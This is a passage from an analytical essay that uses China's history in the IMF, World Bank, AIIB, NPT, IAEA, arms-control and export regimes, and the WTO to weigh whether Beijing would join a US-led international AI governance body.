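The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank lends mainly for development. According to the IMF, each member's quota determines how much it must pay in, how much it can borrow and most of its voting power. Each member also gets the same number of basic votes, which slightly favors small countries. Votes in the World Bank similarly depend on each member's shares in the bank's capital.

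Many IMF decisions need only a simple majority, but changing quotas requires 85 percent of the votes. The United States has 16.5 percent, enough to block a change alone, which no other member can do. Members raised the threshold from 80 to 85 percent in 1978, when the American share was falling toward a fifth. In 1989, the World Bank's members made the same increase to the threshold for amending its charter. The United States could then keep its veto even if its share fell further. A state that joins a US-led AI body hoping that the American share of votes will decline would also need to consider how the voting thresholds can change.

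The People's Republic took over China's seat in the IMF in April 1980 and in the World Bank in May. At the IMF it inherited China's 1945 quota, which Taiwan's government had never increased and which had shrunk to about 1.4 percent of the total. New members normally receive a quota similar to those of comparable economies. Before the end of 1980 the members raised China's quota to about 3 percent and enlarged the executive board so that China could have its own director, concessions that did not threaten the American veto.

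China now has about 6.1 percent of the votes in the IMF and about 6 percent in the World Bank's main lending arm, where it had less than 3 percent before an increase agreed in 2010. Its economy is about a sixth of the world's, and its voting shares are further below its share of the world economy than they were when it joined.

### Loans, advice and their price

Deng Xiaoping told the World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, in April 1980 that China would modernize with or without the bank, but could do it faster with the bank's help. The first loan, in 1981, provided $200 million for Chinese universities. By the early 1990s China was the bank's largest borrower, and it has borrowed more than $60 billion in total. Until 1999, the bank's fund for the poorest countries lent China some of that money almost interest-free. The IMF lent China much less, in 1981 and 1986.

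The World Bank's advice may have been worth as much to China as its loans. Bank economists completed a long study of the Chinese economy in 1981 and another in 1985 that set out options for growth to the end of the century. In September 1985 the bank helped bring foreign economists, including János Kornai and James Tobin, onto a Yangtze cruise ship for a week of discussions with Chinese officials and scholars about moving from central planning toward markets. China was free to ignore most of the advice, because it borrowed mainly for particular projects and seldom had to promise changes in its overall economic policy.

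Membership exposed China to outside pressure. For about a year after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989, the United States and its allies held up new World Bank loans to China, except those for basic human needs. The IMF normally reviews each member's economy every year, but it completed no review of China between 2006 and 2009. Beijing objected to a new IMF rule that might have led the Fund to declare China's currency fundamentally misaligned, and the review went ahead after the IMF softened the way it applied the rule.

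China stayed in both organizations throughout. These episodes are fairly close tests of two rights at stake in an AI body, secure access and freedom from one-sided inspection. They suggest that Beijing can tolerate a temporary loss of benefits, and that it will obstruct an inspection it thinks is aimed at China but stay in the organization. However, a delayed loan matters much less than losing access to a frontier model in a crisis, and economists who study exchange rates see far less than data center inspectors would.

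### Five years' wait for a larger quota

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies. China's share would rise from 4 to 6.4 percent, moving it from sixth place to third. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains that three fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes, had to formally accept the package. The Obama administration had helped negotiate it, and the United States would keep its veto. But Congress had to consent, and did so only on December 18, 2015, in a large spending law.

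The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* records that 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted the reform by January 21, 2016. Without the American share of nearly 17 percent, they would have had about 77 percent, well below the 85 percent required. The reform took effect on January 26, more than five years after the governors had agreed to it.

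That was the last real shift in China's favor at the IMF. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) says the United States led a gradual redistribution of quotas toward faster-growing countries for 25 years, but that the Trump administration opposed any further change. The next review ended in early 2020 with no increase. In December 2023 the governors agreed to raise every member's quota by half, which leaves the shares unchanged. As GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* points out, shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent, so China's share can grow only if other members' shares shrink.

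Beijing thus knows from experience that the US executive branch may promise a larger share in good faith and Congress may leave that promise unfulfilled for years. Forethought's proposal to promise definitive terms after AGI carries the same risk. By then the United States might depend less on its partners than when it made the promise, whereas in the 1960s American dominance was expected to fade.

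### A bank in which China has the veto

Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013. Washington urged its allies to stay out, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and other European governments followed. The bank had 57 prospective members by that June, and Dawn's *China to have veto power in AIIB* named the United States and Japan as the notable absentees. The bank opened in Beijing in January 2016, the same month the IMF reform took effect.

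China provided $29.78 billion of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's initial capital, or 30.34 percent, according to the South China Morning Post. Its voting share was lower, at 26.06 percent, because the charter divides 12 percent of the votes equally among all members and gives each founder 600 extra votes. Major decisions need three quarters of the votes and the support of two thirds of the members. These include choosing the president, lending outside Asia and using the bank's income, according to AJOT's *China to hold some veto powers in new Asian bank*. China is the only member with more than a quarter of the votes, so it is the only one that can block these decisions by itself.

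China's vice finance minister, Shi Yaobin, said that China had not sought a veto and that its share was a natural result of the rules. *China Said to Likely Enjoy Veto Power over AIIB's Big Decisions* (Caixin Global, 2015) cites a source close to the bank as saying that China would let its share fall below a quarter if countries such as the United States and Japan wanted to join. Neither joined, so nobody has tested the offer. China's share is still above a quarter, though the bank now has more than a hundred members.

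The veto was probably deliberate. The Center for Global Development calls it a key feature of the bank's governance and notes that China's share was only slightly above what it needed. It also observes that the Chinese drafters were careful to require a supermajority for decisions about the balance of power between the board and the management. The economist Sandra Heep, whom Russell quotes, compares China's position with that of the United States in the IMF and the World Bank. When China had the chance to design a bank, it kept weighted voting and gave itself the position that the United States has in those institutions. As at the UN, China seems to have cared much more about its own rank than about whether votes were equal.

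In Hong Kong in June 2015, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, partly blamed Congress for the AIIB, saying that lawmakers should have approved the IMF reform. The timing supports him, since the reform had been pending for almost three years when Xi announced the bank. Beijing had good reason to start its own institution if it could not get a fair share of an existing one.

But the idea of an Asian infrastructure bank is older than the reform. An official of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank close to the government, proposed one in April 2009 at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China. China also had other motives. It held nearly $4 trillion in foreign reserves, its construction and steel companies had more capacity than they could use at home, and Xi was launching the foreign infrastructure program now called the Belt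 and Road Initiative. A larger IMF quota would have done little for any of this, because the IMF doesn't finance railways or ports. The Asian Development Bank does, but Japan and the United States each have more than twice China's votes there.

China would therefore probably have founded the AIIB even if Congress had acted promptly. Records of the Chinese leadership's discussions in 2012 and 2013 could settle this, if they ever become public. The delay may better explain why so many American allies joined, since Washington could hardly tell them that China should work within the existing institutions while Congress was blocking a modest Chinese gain in one of them. China treated the AIIB as an addition to those institutions. It kept its seats in the IMF and the World Bank, accepted the larger quota when it came, and has had the AIIB finance many projects jointly with the World Bank.

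### Taiwan's seat

In Intelsat, Beijing would not share membership with Taipei, which had ratified the permanent treaty in February 1972. According to the German chronicle China aktuell (1976), 95 states agreed to admit the People's Republic in Taiwan's place. Taipei gave notice on September 10, 1976, and left three months later. Beijing joined the following August but still attached a declaration about the earlier signatures. The declaration, as recorded in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, calls them the work of "the Chiang clique usurping the name of China" and pronounces them null and void.

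In the autumn of 1976 Beijing also demanded that the IMF expel Taiwan immediately, citing the UN resolution of 1971. It had to wait until 1980, the year after the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing. The IMF and the World Bank then treated the matter as a question of which government represented China. Because no new country was joining, Beijing took over Taiwan's seat as an original member. This also made China formally a founding member of both institutions, however few votes it had, a status that Forethought's plan does not offer it.

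Beijing joined the Asian Development Bank in March 1986 through a compromise, accepting Taiwan's presence in return for a name that did not suggest a separate state. Taiwan had helped found the bank in 1966, and many members, above all the United States, opposed expelling it. Beijing joined on condition that Taiwan change its name in the bank to "Taipei, China". Taiwan kept its membership and votes but rejected the name, stayed away from the annual meetings of 1986 and 1987, and then returned under protest.

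Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum for trade and economic policy, used a similar formula in 1991. It calls its members "economies", which avoids the question of statehood, and China, Hong Kong and Taiwan joined at the same time. Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei" and, by an understanding with Beijing, doesn't send its president or foreign minister to the meetings. Taiwan later also joined the World Trade Organization under a nonstate formula.

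Beijing offered Taiwan less in its own bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). Taiwan applied in 2015 but did not become a founding member. In 2016 the bank's president, Jin Liqun, said that Taiwan would have to apply through the finance ministry in Beijing, and Taipei refused. The bank's charter requires this route for any applicant that is not sovereign or not responsible for its own foreign relations, so applying that way would have meant admitting that Taiwan was one or the other. Beijing has thus tolerated Taiwan only where other members insisted, and has otherwise pushed it out or kept it out.

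Forethought's choice of "Chinese Taipei" follows the compromises of 1986 and 1991, which are good evidence that Beijing could accept Taiwan as a fellow member under that name. But those compromises covered development loans and trade talks. An AI body might inspect data centers, handle military secrets and promise to respect its members' sovereignty, and Beijing could see Taiwan's signature on the body's treaty as recognition of a separate state. The sponsors would also want TSMC's chips from the first day, so they might bring Taiwan in before China. Beijing would then find a rival government already inside, as it did at the Asian Development Bank, but in a field much closer to defense.

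## Refusing and then joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China took a low rank in Intelsat, the IMF and the World Bank, and gained technology, loans and Taiwan's seat in return. It qualified for the upper of the two tiers in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, but it did not join until March 1992. High rank alone was evidently not enough to persuade it to join. China's record on other arms-control agreements, which combined rank and the burdens of membership in different ways, helps to show how much each matters to Beijing.

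### Two tiers and a cut-off date

The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. They may keep their weapons, but they must not help other countries acquire any and promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

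Washington and Moscow drafted most of the treaty and China took no part, but China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a bomb before the 1967 cut-off. India first tested in 1974, so it can join only by giving up its weapons. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty can veto amendments, and inspectors have no right to enter their weapons plants.

### Why China attacked both treaties

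China's quarrel with nuclear arms control began before it had a bomb. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had already tested extensively in the air and could continue underground. China was fourteen months from its first test, which took place on a tower in the open air, so joining the ban would have halted its program just before it succeeded. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) cites a count of seven American threats to use nuclear weapons against China in the 1950s. Mao had concluded that China needed its own bomb to deter such threats.

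Beijing presented its objection as a matter of principle. In a 1963 statement, the government said that nuclear weapons protected peace if socialist countries held them and endangered it if imperialist countries did. In June 1968 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called the NPT "a big nuclear collusion of the United States and the Soviet Union". Chinese officials also argued that the superpowers' arsenals drove other countries to build bombs, so the superpowers had to disarm first.

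In practice China was more cautious. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said in 1965 that it was unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs, and China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya. Pakistan was the exception. Medeiros concludes from American intelligence and press reports that China probably gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s.

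By 1968 the NPT no longer threatened China's own weapons and would even have made them legitimate. But joining would have weakened China's claim to speak for countries without the bomb, and its later help to Pakistan would have broken the treaty. The second drawback had largely disappeared by the time China joined, because Pakistan probably had its first device by about 1989.

### Into the IAEA without the treaty

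China joined the IAEA mainly because it wanted foreign reactors, eight years before it joined the NPT. It hoped to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but could not design or build the plants itself. China and the United States began talks on civilian nuclear cooperation in 1981, but the United States suspended them the next year because China was selling nuclear material abroad without requiring inspection. Its customers included Argentina, Brazil, India and South Africa.

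The talks resumed in July 1983, and China became an IAEA member on January 1, 1984. It promised to require IAEA inspection of all its nuclear exports, a condition it had rejected in 1982. That month Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House that China did not "advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation". In 1985 China also offered to let inspectors into some civilian nuclear plants of its own choosing, which no rule required of a nuclear-weapon state. Medeiros says China gave up nothing by making this offer and thinks it wanted to narrow the difference between the two tiers.

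China had now accepted much of the NPT's substance but still refused to sign it. Medeiros explains that Deng was consolidating his power and pushing through controversial economic reforms, and that signing would have been too visible a break with Mao. This is some evidence that appearances can constrain Chinese leaders apart from any material interest. But the constraint came from Mao's legacy rather than the unequal treaties, and it lasted only a few years.

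Altman and Lehane both cite the IAEA as a model for an AI body. China joined the IAEA 27 years after it was founded, but not as a junior member. Since 1984 it has held one of the board seats reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and its military program remains closed to inspectors. An AI body on the same terms would give China a seat among the leaders and inspect other countries' data centers much more closely than Chinese or American ones. China's acceptance of the IAEA is therefore weak evidence that it would accept compulsory inspection of its own laboratories.

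### Why China joined in 1992

American pressure is one explanation for China's entry into the NPT. Medeiros argues that US diplomacy played a significant part in changing Chinese nonproliferation policy as a whole. The US Congress had approved the nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985 but attached conditions that kept it from taking effect. China's nuclear industry came to support joining the NPT as a way to get American reactors. But Washington had been pressing China to sign since the early 1980s, so pressure alone cannot explain why Beijing agreed in 1991.

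China's isolation explains the timing better. After the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989, Beijing wanted to show that it was a responsible power. It announced its decision to join the treaty in August 1991, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, the first G7 leader to come since the crackdown. Kaifu had made nuclear proliferation a main item on his agenda. Japan supplied about 70 percent of China's development aid but had suspended much of it, and the two governments discussed about $6 billion in assistance during the visit.

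In June 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, which added to the pressure on China. The French had not told Beijing beforehand, and their joining would leave China as the only declared nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty. That same month Chinese officials told a senior American diplomat that they were "seriously considering" signing. Medeiros thinks France affected only the timing, since China's internal debate had started in 1987 or 1988. China joined several months before France did.

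The debate also started too early for the isolation after 1989 to have prompted it. Officials and scholars working on arms control had noticed that China already observed most of the treaty's obligations, so joining would require few changes. The United States and the Soviet Union were reducing their arsenals, which weakened the old argument that the superpowers must disarm first. About 140 states had joined by 1990, many of them the developing countries China claimed to speak for. Zou Yunhua, an arms-control expert in the Chinese army, wrote that year that the treaty had flaws but contributed to international security.

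In 1996, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished learning, in which officials come to want something different, from adaptation, in which they pursue old aims by new means. He found more adaptation than learning in China's arms-control policy. Zou's article might show that Chinese experts had learned to see proliferation as a danger, but governments can change policy without changing their minds. Medeiros's evidence for the internal debate comes largely from interviews with Chinese arms-control officials and experts, who may have exaggerated their own influence. Johnston's finding is also supported by later events, because China kept building reactors in Pakistan after joining a suppliers' group whose rules would normally forbid new ones.

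*A subtle call to greatness*, by Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, argues that while there were two superpowers, a country that refused the treaty could more easily evade pressure from either, and that nonproliferation became much stronger once the United States was the only one. This explanation fits the early 1990s well, though China announced its decision to join a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It would also predict that pressure works less well in AI, where China is the second power and can offer other countries an alternative.

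The most likely explanation combines these causes. By the late 1980s joining would have required China to give up very little, and after 1989 staying out became more damaging. Minutes of the leadership's discussions in 1990 and 1991 could show whether the experts had persuaded anyone before Beijing needed Kaifu's visit to succeed. China's isolation outside the NPT would be hard to repeat with an AI body. Nearly every other country, including most of China's friends, had joined the NPT by the time China did, and staying out of a club of a dozen US allies would not isolate it in the same way.

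### Equal rules for chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The Chemical Weapons Convention places the same obligations on every member. Each must destroy its chemical weapons, declare the relevant parts of its chemical industry and admit international inspectors. Any member can also demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. China signed in January 1993 and ratified in April 1997, days before the convention took effect. By joining, it accepted more intrusive inspection than the NPT had ever required of it.

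The Chemical Weapons Convention offered China more than equal rank. China helped negotiate the rules, which protect members from intrusive inspections. Three quarters of the executive council can stop a challenge inspection that they consider abusive, and the inspected country can cover sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. No member has yet demanded such an inspection. China also gained a benefit that few other members did, because the convention required Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned on Chinese soil in the Second World War.

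In the summer of 1993, after China had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but before it ratified it, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks. A search in a Saudi port found no such ingredients, and Washington refused to apologize. The affair caused lasting anger in China, but Beijing ratified the convention anyway. It apparently distinguished between inspections that the United States could impose and inspections that bound both countries.

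China gave up more under a second agreement with equal rules, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and China only 45, so an equal ban preserved a large American advantage in test data. Medeiros (2001) describes the two governments as far apart on several issues when negotiations began in 1994. China bargained hard over inspections in particular, and the final text requires at least 30 of the 51 council members to approve each one. China continued testing until July 1996 and signed the treaty in September.

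Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban, so it has never taken effect. China's signature still shows that it can accept a limit while it is behind, at least once it has finished the work it considers essential. It refused the 1963 ban because it came too early. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on training that took effect after Chinese developers had built the models Beijing thinks it needs. Nobody can say when that might be, because AI is advancing quickly and the Chinese leadership has not said what would be enough.

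### Export rules that others had written

China followed some export control rules without belonging to the group that made them. The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, without China, to restrict sales of missiles and missile parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes China's promise to abide by the group's guidelines as a response to pressure from the United States and others. Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991 and lifted them after China made the promise in early 1992.

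China committed itself to the original guidelines but not to the members' later revisions. According to Medeiros, Chinese companies also continued to help the missile programs of Pakistan and Iran, and American policy had much less effect on China's missile exports than on its nuclear exports. China applied to join in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, did not agree to admit it. The United States had doubts about China's continuing exports. China is still not a member.

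China had more success joining the groups that control nuclear exports. In 1996 Washington threatened sanctions after a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets, a part for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Beijing promised to stop all help to uninspected nuclear plants. The next year it issued public export rules with a control list identical to that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it had not yet joined. In October 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee, whose members agree on which nuclear goods to export only under IAEA inspection. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, the same year the Missile Technology Control Regime did not admit it.

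China also accepted a restriction in 1997 that applied to no other country. At a summit with President Clinton, Jiang Zemin agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran once two small projects were complete, and canceled the sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant. The NPT did not require this, because it allows civilian nuclear trade with any member in good standing, which Iran then was. In return for China's promise, the United States agreed to put their dormant 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement into effect. According to Medeiros, Chinese leaders mainly wanted better relations with the United States, and some saw such promises as political commitments that depended on those relations.

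China can therefore accept rules it did not write, and even terms that apply to it alone, if it gets something valuable in return, but it may keep them only as long as the benefits continue. Under OpenAI's plan of September 2026, China would be expected to follow standards without a seat in the body that sets them, similar to its past position toward the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). On this precedent, Beijing might adopt the parts that suited it and ignore later revisions.

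A US-led body would also have to decide who judges whether China complies. Frieman, in *China, Arms Control, and Non-Proliferation*, finds that China's record from 1985 to 2001 was acceptable by international standards but did not always meet American expectations. For example, in early 1991 American satellites detected a research reactor that China was building in Algeria, and members of Congress and the press accused Beijing of breaking its promises. Beijing answered that it had signed the contract in 1983, before it joined the IAEA, and Algeria agreed to inspection. It then emerged that Chinese officials had given the State Department a copy of the contract in 1988, but the department had neither translated it nor passed it on.

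### Three-way limits and the talks of November 2026

China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear arsenals. Here, too, it could have had the highest rank, since the United States wanted it as the third party to a great-power treaty. In 2020 Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, AFP's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'* (2026) reported another refusal. The Standard's *China says expiration of US Russia arms treaty regrettable* quoted a ministry spokesman's explanation that China's forces were "not on the same level" as those of the other two.

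The sizes of the three arsenals support this explanation. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian ones at more than 5,000 each. A freeze at current levels would fix China at about an eighth of either. A common ceiling would look fairer, and one set at New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would leave China room to grow. But any such treaty needs inspections and exchanges of data, which are riskiest for the smallest power because a country with few missiles relies partly on secrecy to protect them from a first strike.

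On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and committed to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no limits or timetable. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will engage in arms control.

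Xi may have dropped the condition or left it out. The dialogue has few drawbacks for China and treats it as an equal of the two larger nuclear powers, so agreeing to it did not require a change of policy. China had also left earlier talks easily. After discussing nuclear arms control with American officials in November 2023, it declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* had urged Trump to offer Beijing bilateral talks, and noted that the NPT already obliges China to negotiate in good faith.

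On the morning of the summit, Trump hinted at China's terms when he told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building warheads if the United States cut its own arsenal by 2,000. If he reported this accurately, Beijing was asking for much less than equality, because the United States would still have some 3,000 warheads, about five times as many as China. Trump called such a cut "a hard thing", and *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (Abdalla, 2026) reported that he cast doubt on it again after the talks. The offer would be more convincing if a Chinese official confirmed it.

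### What an AI body would ask that the NPT did not

The NPT never required China to give up its nuclear weapons or stop making them, and China has built up its arsenal to more than 600 warheads since joining. Most of the plans for AI would restrict what China can do next. Under Forethought's plan, China would need approval from an American-led project for its largest training runs, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban such runs outright. In what China would have to give up, these plans are much closer to the three-way limits it has refused than to the treaty it joined.

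The treaty's cut-off date would be easier to adapt to an AI body, which could reserve its top rank for every country whose companies had trained a model of a certain size by a certain day. China would qualify, and the two sides would not have to negotiate whether it deserved a founder's place. Beijing would probably not mind that most other countries ranked below it. It once denounced the NPT as a superpower plot, but it has held a place in the treaty's upper tier since 1992. But the United States would have to give up the idea of leading alone.

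Even then, China would probably want something in return for accepting a cap on training while it was behind. If Trump's account of the warhead talks is any guide, it might settle for a smaller American lead rather than parity. In AI, the US could narrow its lead by giving China access to advanced chips, or by pausing long enough for Chinese developers to partly catch up.

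## Joining the World Trade Organization on China-specific terms

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on December 11, 2001. It received the same vote as every other member but accepted obligations that no other member had. The WTO sets trade rules and settles disputes about them, and a country that wants to join must negotiate its terms with existing members. Several of China's terms made it easier for other countries to keep out Chinese goods. Critics in Beijing compared the concessions to Japan's demands of 1915, but China's leaders signed. Their decision is the best available evidence of how far the memory of the unequal treaties constrains them.

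### From application to entry

China was an original party to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the WTO, but the Nationalist government withdrew in 1950 after fleeing to Taiwan. On July 10, 1986, Beijing asked to resume China's place. The IMF had accepted a similar claim and treated Beijing as an original member without further bargaining. The GATT's members wanted negotiations first, and in March 1987, according to the WTO, they set up a working party to examine the request.

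The talks went slowly because the GATT's rules were designed for economies in which markets set prices, and China still had a planned economy. The Tiananmen crackdown interrupted the talks in 1989. They became more serious after the Party adopted the goal of a "socialist market economy" in 1992, but China missed the founding of the WTO in January 1995 and applied that December as a newcomer. The WTO's founding agreement lets a country join "on terms to be agreed" and sets no limit on what existing members may ask.

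*Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (Lai, 2001) reports that China cut its average tariff from 43 to 17 percent between 1996 and 1999. China also reached separate agreements with twelve members, including the United States in November 1999 and the European Union in May 2000. Trade ministers approved the terms at Doha on November 10, 2001. The preamble to China's protocol of accession, in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), notes that China was an original party to the GATT, but this did not get it better terms.

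### Obligations for one member

WTO members make different promises about how far they will open their markets, but the rules of conduct should in principle be the same for everyone. *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System* (Julia Ya Qin, 2003) shows how far China's terms departed from this principle. The other fifteen members that had joined since 1995 signed standard protocols of no more than two pages and accepted very few extra rules. The main text of China's protocol ran to eleven pages, with nine annexes and 143 binding paragraphs from the working party's report.

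Some of the extra obligations, which trade lawyers call "WTO-plus", committed China to a particular economic system. It had to let markets set nearly all prices, stop influencing the commercial decisions of state companies, and, within three years, let any company import and export most goods. It could not make foreign investors hand over technology in return for permission to invest, although WTO members had never agreed on general rules for investment. It also had to translate every trade-related law and regulation, including those of local governments, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days after it took effect. Qin thought this requirement was nearly impossible to meet and expected China to break some of the transparency rules.

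Other terms, which Qin calls "WTO-minus", gave China's exports less protection than a member's exports normally have. The table compares five China-specific terms of both kinds with the ordinary rules.

| Term | Ordinary rule | Rule for China | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping cases (section 15) | Compare the export price with the exporter's home price | Importing country may use other prices unless producers prove that market conditions prevail | December 2016, in part |
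| Product safeguard (section 16) | Requires serious injury and covers imports from all countries | Requires only material injury and can cover China alone | December 2013 |
| Textile safeguard | No special safeguard after 2004 | Growth in shipments limited to 7.5 percent, or 6 percent for wool | December 2008 |
| Special reviews (section 18) | None | Eight yearly reviews and a final one | By December 2011 |
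| Farm subsidies | Exempt up to 5 percent of a crop's value in developed countries, 10 percent in developing ones | Exempt up to 8.5 percent | None |

A safeguard is a temporary limit on imports that are harming a domestic industry, even if the exporter has done nothing unfair. Under section 16, a country could ask China for talks and restrict the Chinese product if they reached no agreement within 60 days. Other countries could then restrict the same goods to keep them from being diverted to their own markets. The WTO working party's report records the Chinese negotiator's concern that governments had little experience with such a rule and needed to apply objective criteria. The textile safeguard worked even faster, because China had to hold back its shipments from the time a country asked for talks until the talks ended.

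The special reviews were one-sided inspections meant to check whether China was keeping its promises. The WTO periodically examines every member's trade policy, but not to enforce particular obligations. Each special review involved sixteen committees and then the General Council, which represents all members. Qin cites a press report that the United States had insisted on the reviews. In the first year, China refused to give one committee written answers to questions from the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada, and the review ended without conclusions. China obstructed the review but remained a member, as it did in its later dispute with the IMF over currency.

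The farm-subsidy rule put China between developed and developing countries. On a harvest worth $20 billion, a developed country can give $1 billion in exempt support and a developing country $2 billion, while China can give $1.7 billion. China must also count some kinds of aid that other developing countries may leave out.

The members did not explain in the protocol or the report why China needed special rules. Qin infers that the reason was China's size, because the major trading powers wanted its market and feared its exports. Qin warned that rules aimed at one country create different classes of member. *The Conundrum of WTO Accession Protocols* (2014), also by Qin, adds that other international organizations do not hold newcomers to stricter rules than original members. *The WTO-Plus Obligations*, a chapter in the WTO's online library, disputes that there are two classes, on the grounds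 that each country negotiates its own entry and the rules evolve over time. That explains why terms vary among newcomers but hardly explains why only Chinese goods faced a special safeguard.

China still had full rights in the WTO's decisions. Each member has one vote, and members nearly always decide by consensus, so China could block new rules from the day it joined. It could also bring cases against any other member. Of the four rights that matter in an AI body, China gave up freedom from one-sided inspection for ten years and accepted a charter it had not shaped. In return it got an equal vote, legally protected access to markets, and a role in writing all later rules.

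### How another country's prices raise a duty

Section 15 concerns dumping, the sale of goods abroad for less than their normal value. If dumped imports injure a domestic industry, the importing country may charge a duty up to the difference. Normal value is usually the price the exporter charges for the same product at home. Because US officials treat China as a nonmarket economy, they consider its home prices unreliable. The Commerce Department instead constructs a value from prices in a surrogate country such as India, according to *U.S.-China Trade* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

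Suppose a Chinese company sells a metal chair for $50 both at home and in the United States. Under the ordinary method, the company is not dumping, and the duty is zero. Under the surrogate method, investigators start from what the company used to make the chair, say 10 kilograms of steel and four hours of labor. In China, steel costs $2.50 a kilogram and labor $2 an hour, for a total of $33. In the surrogate country, the prices are $3.20 and $2.50, so the same inputs cost $42. Energy, overhead and profit add $17 in China but $23 at surrogate rates, so investigators set the chair's normal value at $65. Because this is $15 more than the US price, they find that the company is dumping, and the importer pays a duty of 30 percent on the $50 price.

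The result may be fair. If the Chinese government had supplied the steel below cost, the home price of $50 would hide a subsidy, and the surrogate price might be a better guide. A surrogate country with lower prices could also produce a lower duty. But the company cannot know in advance which country's prices investigators will choose, so it cannot reliably set a price that avoids the duty. Companies that fail to show that their exports are free of government control receive a single country-wide rate. GAO concluded that ending the method would lower duties for some Chinese companies but not all.

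### Zhu Rongji's offer of April 1999

The talks came closest to collapse over a Chinese offer that the United States turned down. Premier Zhu Rongji brought the offer when he arrived in the United States on April 6, 1999. According to Fewsmith's *China and the WTO* (1999), its concessions went further than American business had dared to hope a few months earlier. President Clinton's foreign policy advisers wanted to accept, but he sided with his domestic advisers, who warned that Congress would reject any deal that did not protect American unions and industries competing with China.

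A joint statement from the White House (1999) the next day listed the unresolved issues: how to ensure implementation, the rules on textiles, and how long the provisions on dumping and safeguards would last. By then, China had evidently accepted special treatment in principle and was bargaining over its duration.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) then posted a 17-page list of China's concessions on its website. Fewsmith suggests that it wanted to rally American companies and stop Beijing from retreating, but he considers this almost as great a mistake as rejecting the offer. Chinese ministries that expected to lose from foreign competition now complained openly, and the telecommunications minister reportedly offered to resign. Online writers and student demonstrators called Zhu a traitor, and some critics called his concessions the "new 21 demands selling out the country".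 Japan had presented the original Twenty-One Demands in 1915 to gain control over much of China's economy and politics, and China observed National Humiliation Day on the anniversary of accepting most of them.

The bombing of the Belgrade embassy on May 8 then halted the trade talks for four months, and nationalists in the military turned on the Party's leader, Jiang Zemin, who had pushed for entry. Li Peng, the previous premier and a longtime obstacle to a deal, reportedly attacked Zhu at a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. A colleague took over Zhu's responsibility for state-owned companies. Fewsmith writes that Jiang agreed with Li's criticism and let Zhu take the blame, but Lai reports that Jiang defended Zhu at another meeting and said he had stayed within the Politburo's limits. Fewsmith relied on anonymous interviews and Lai largely on press reports, so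 neither account is certain.

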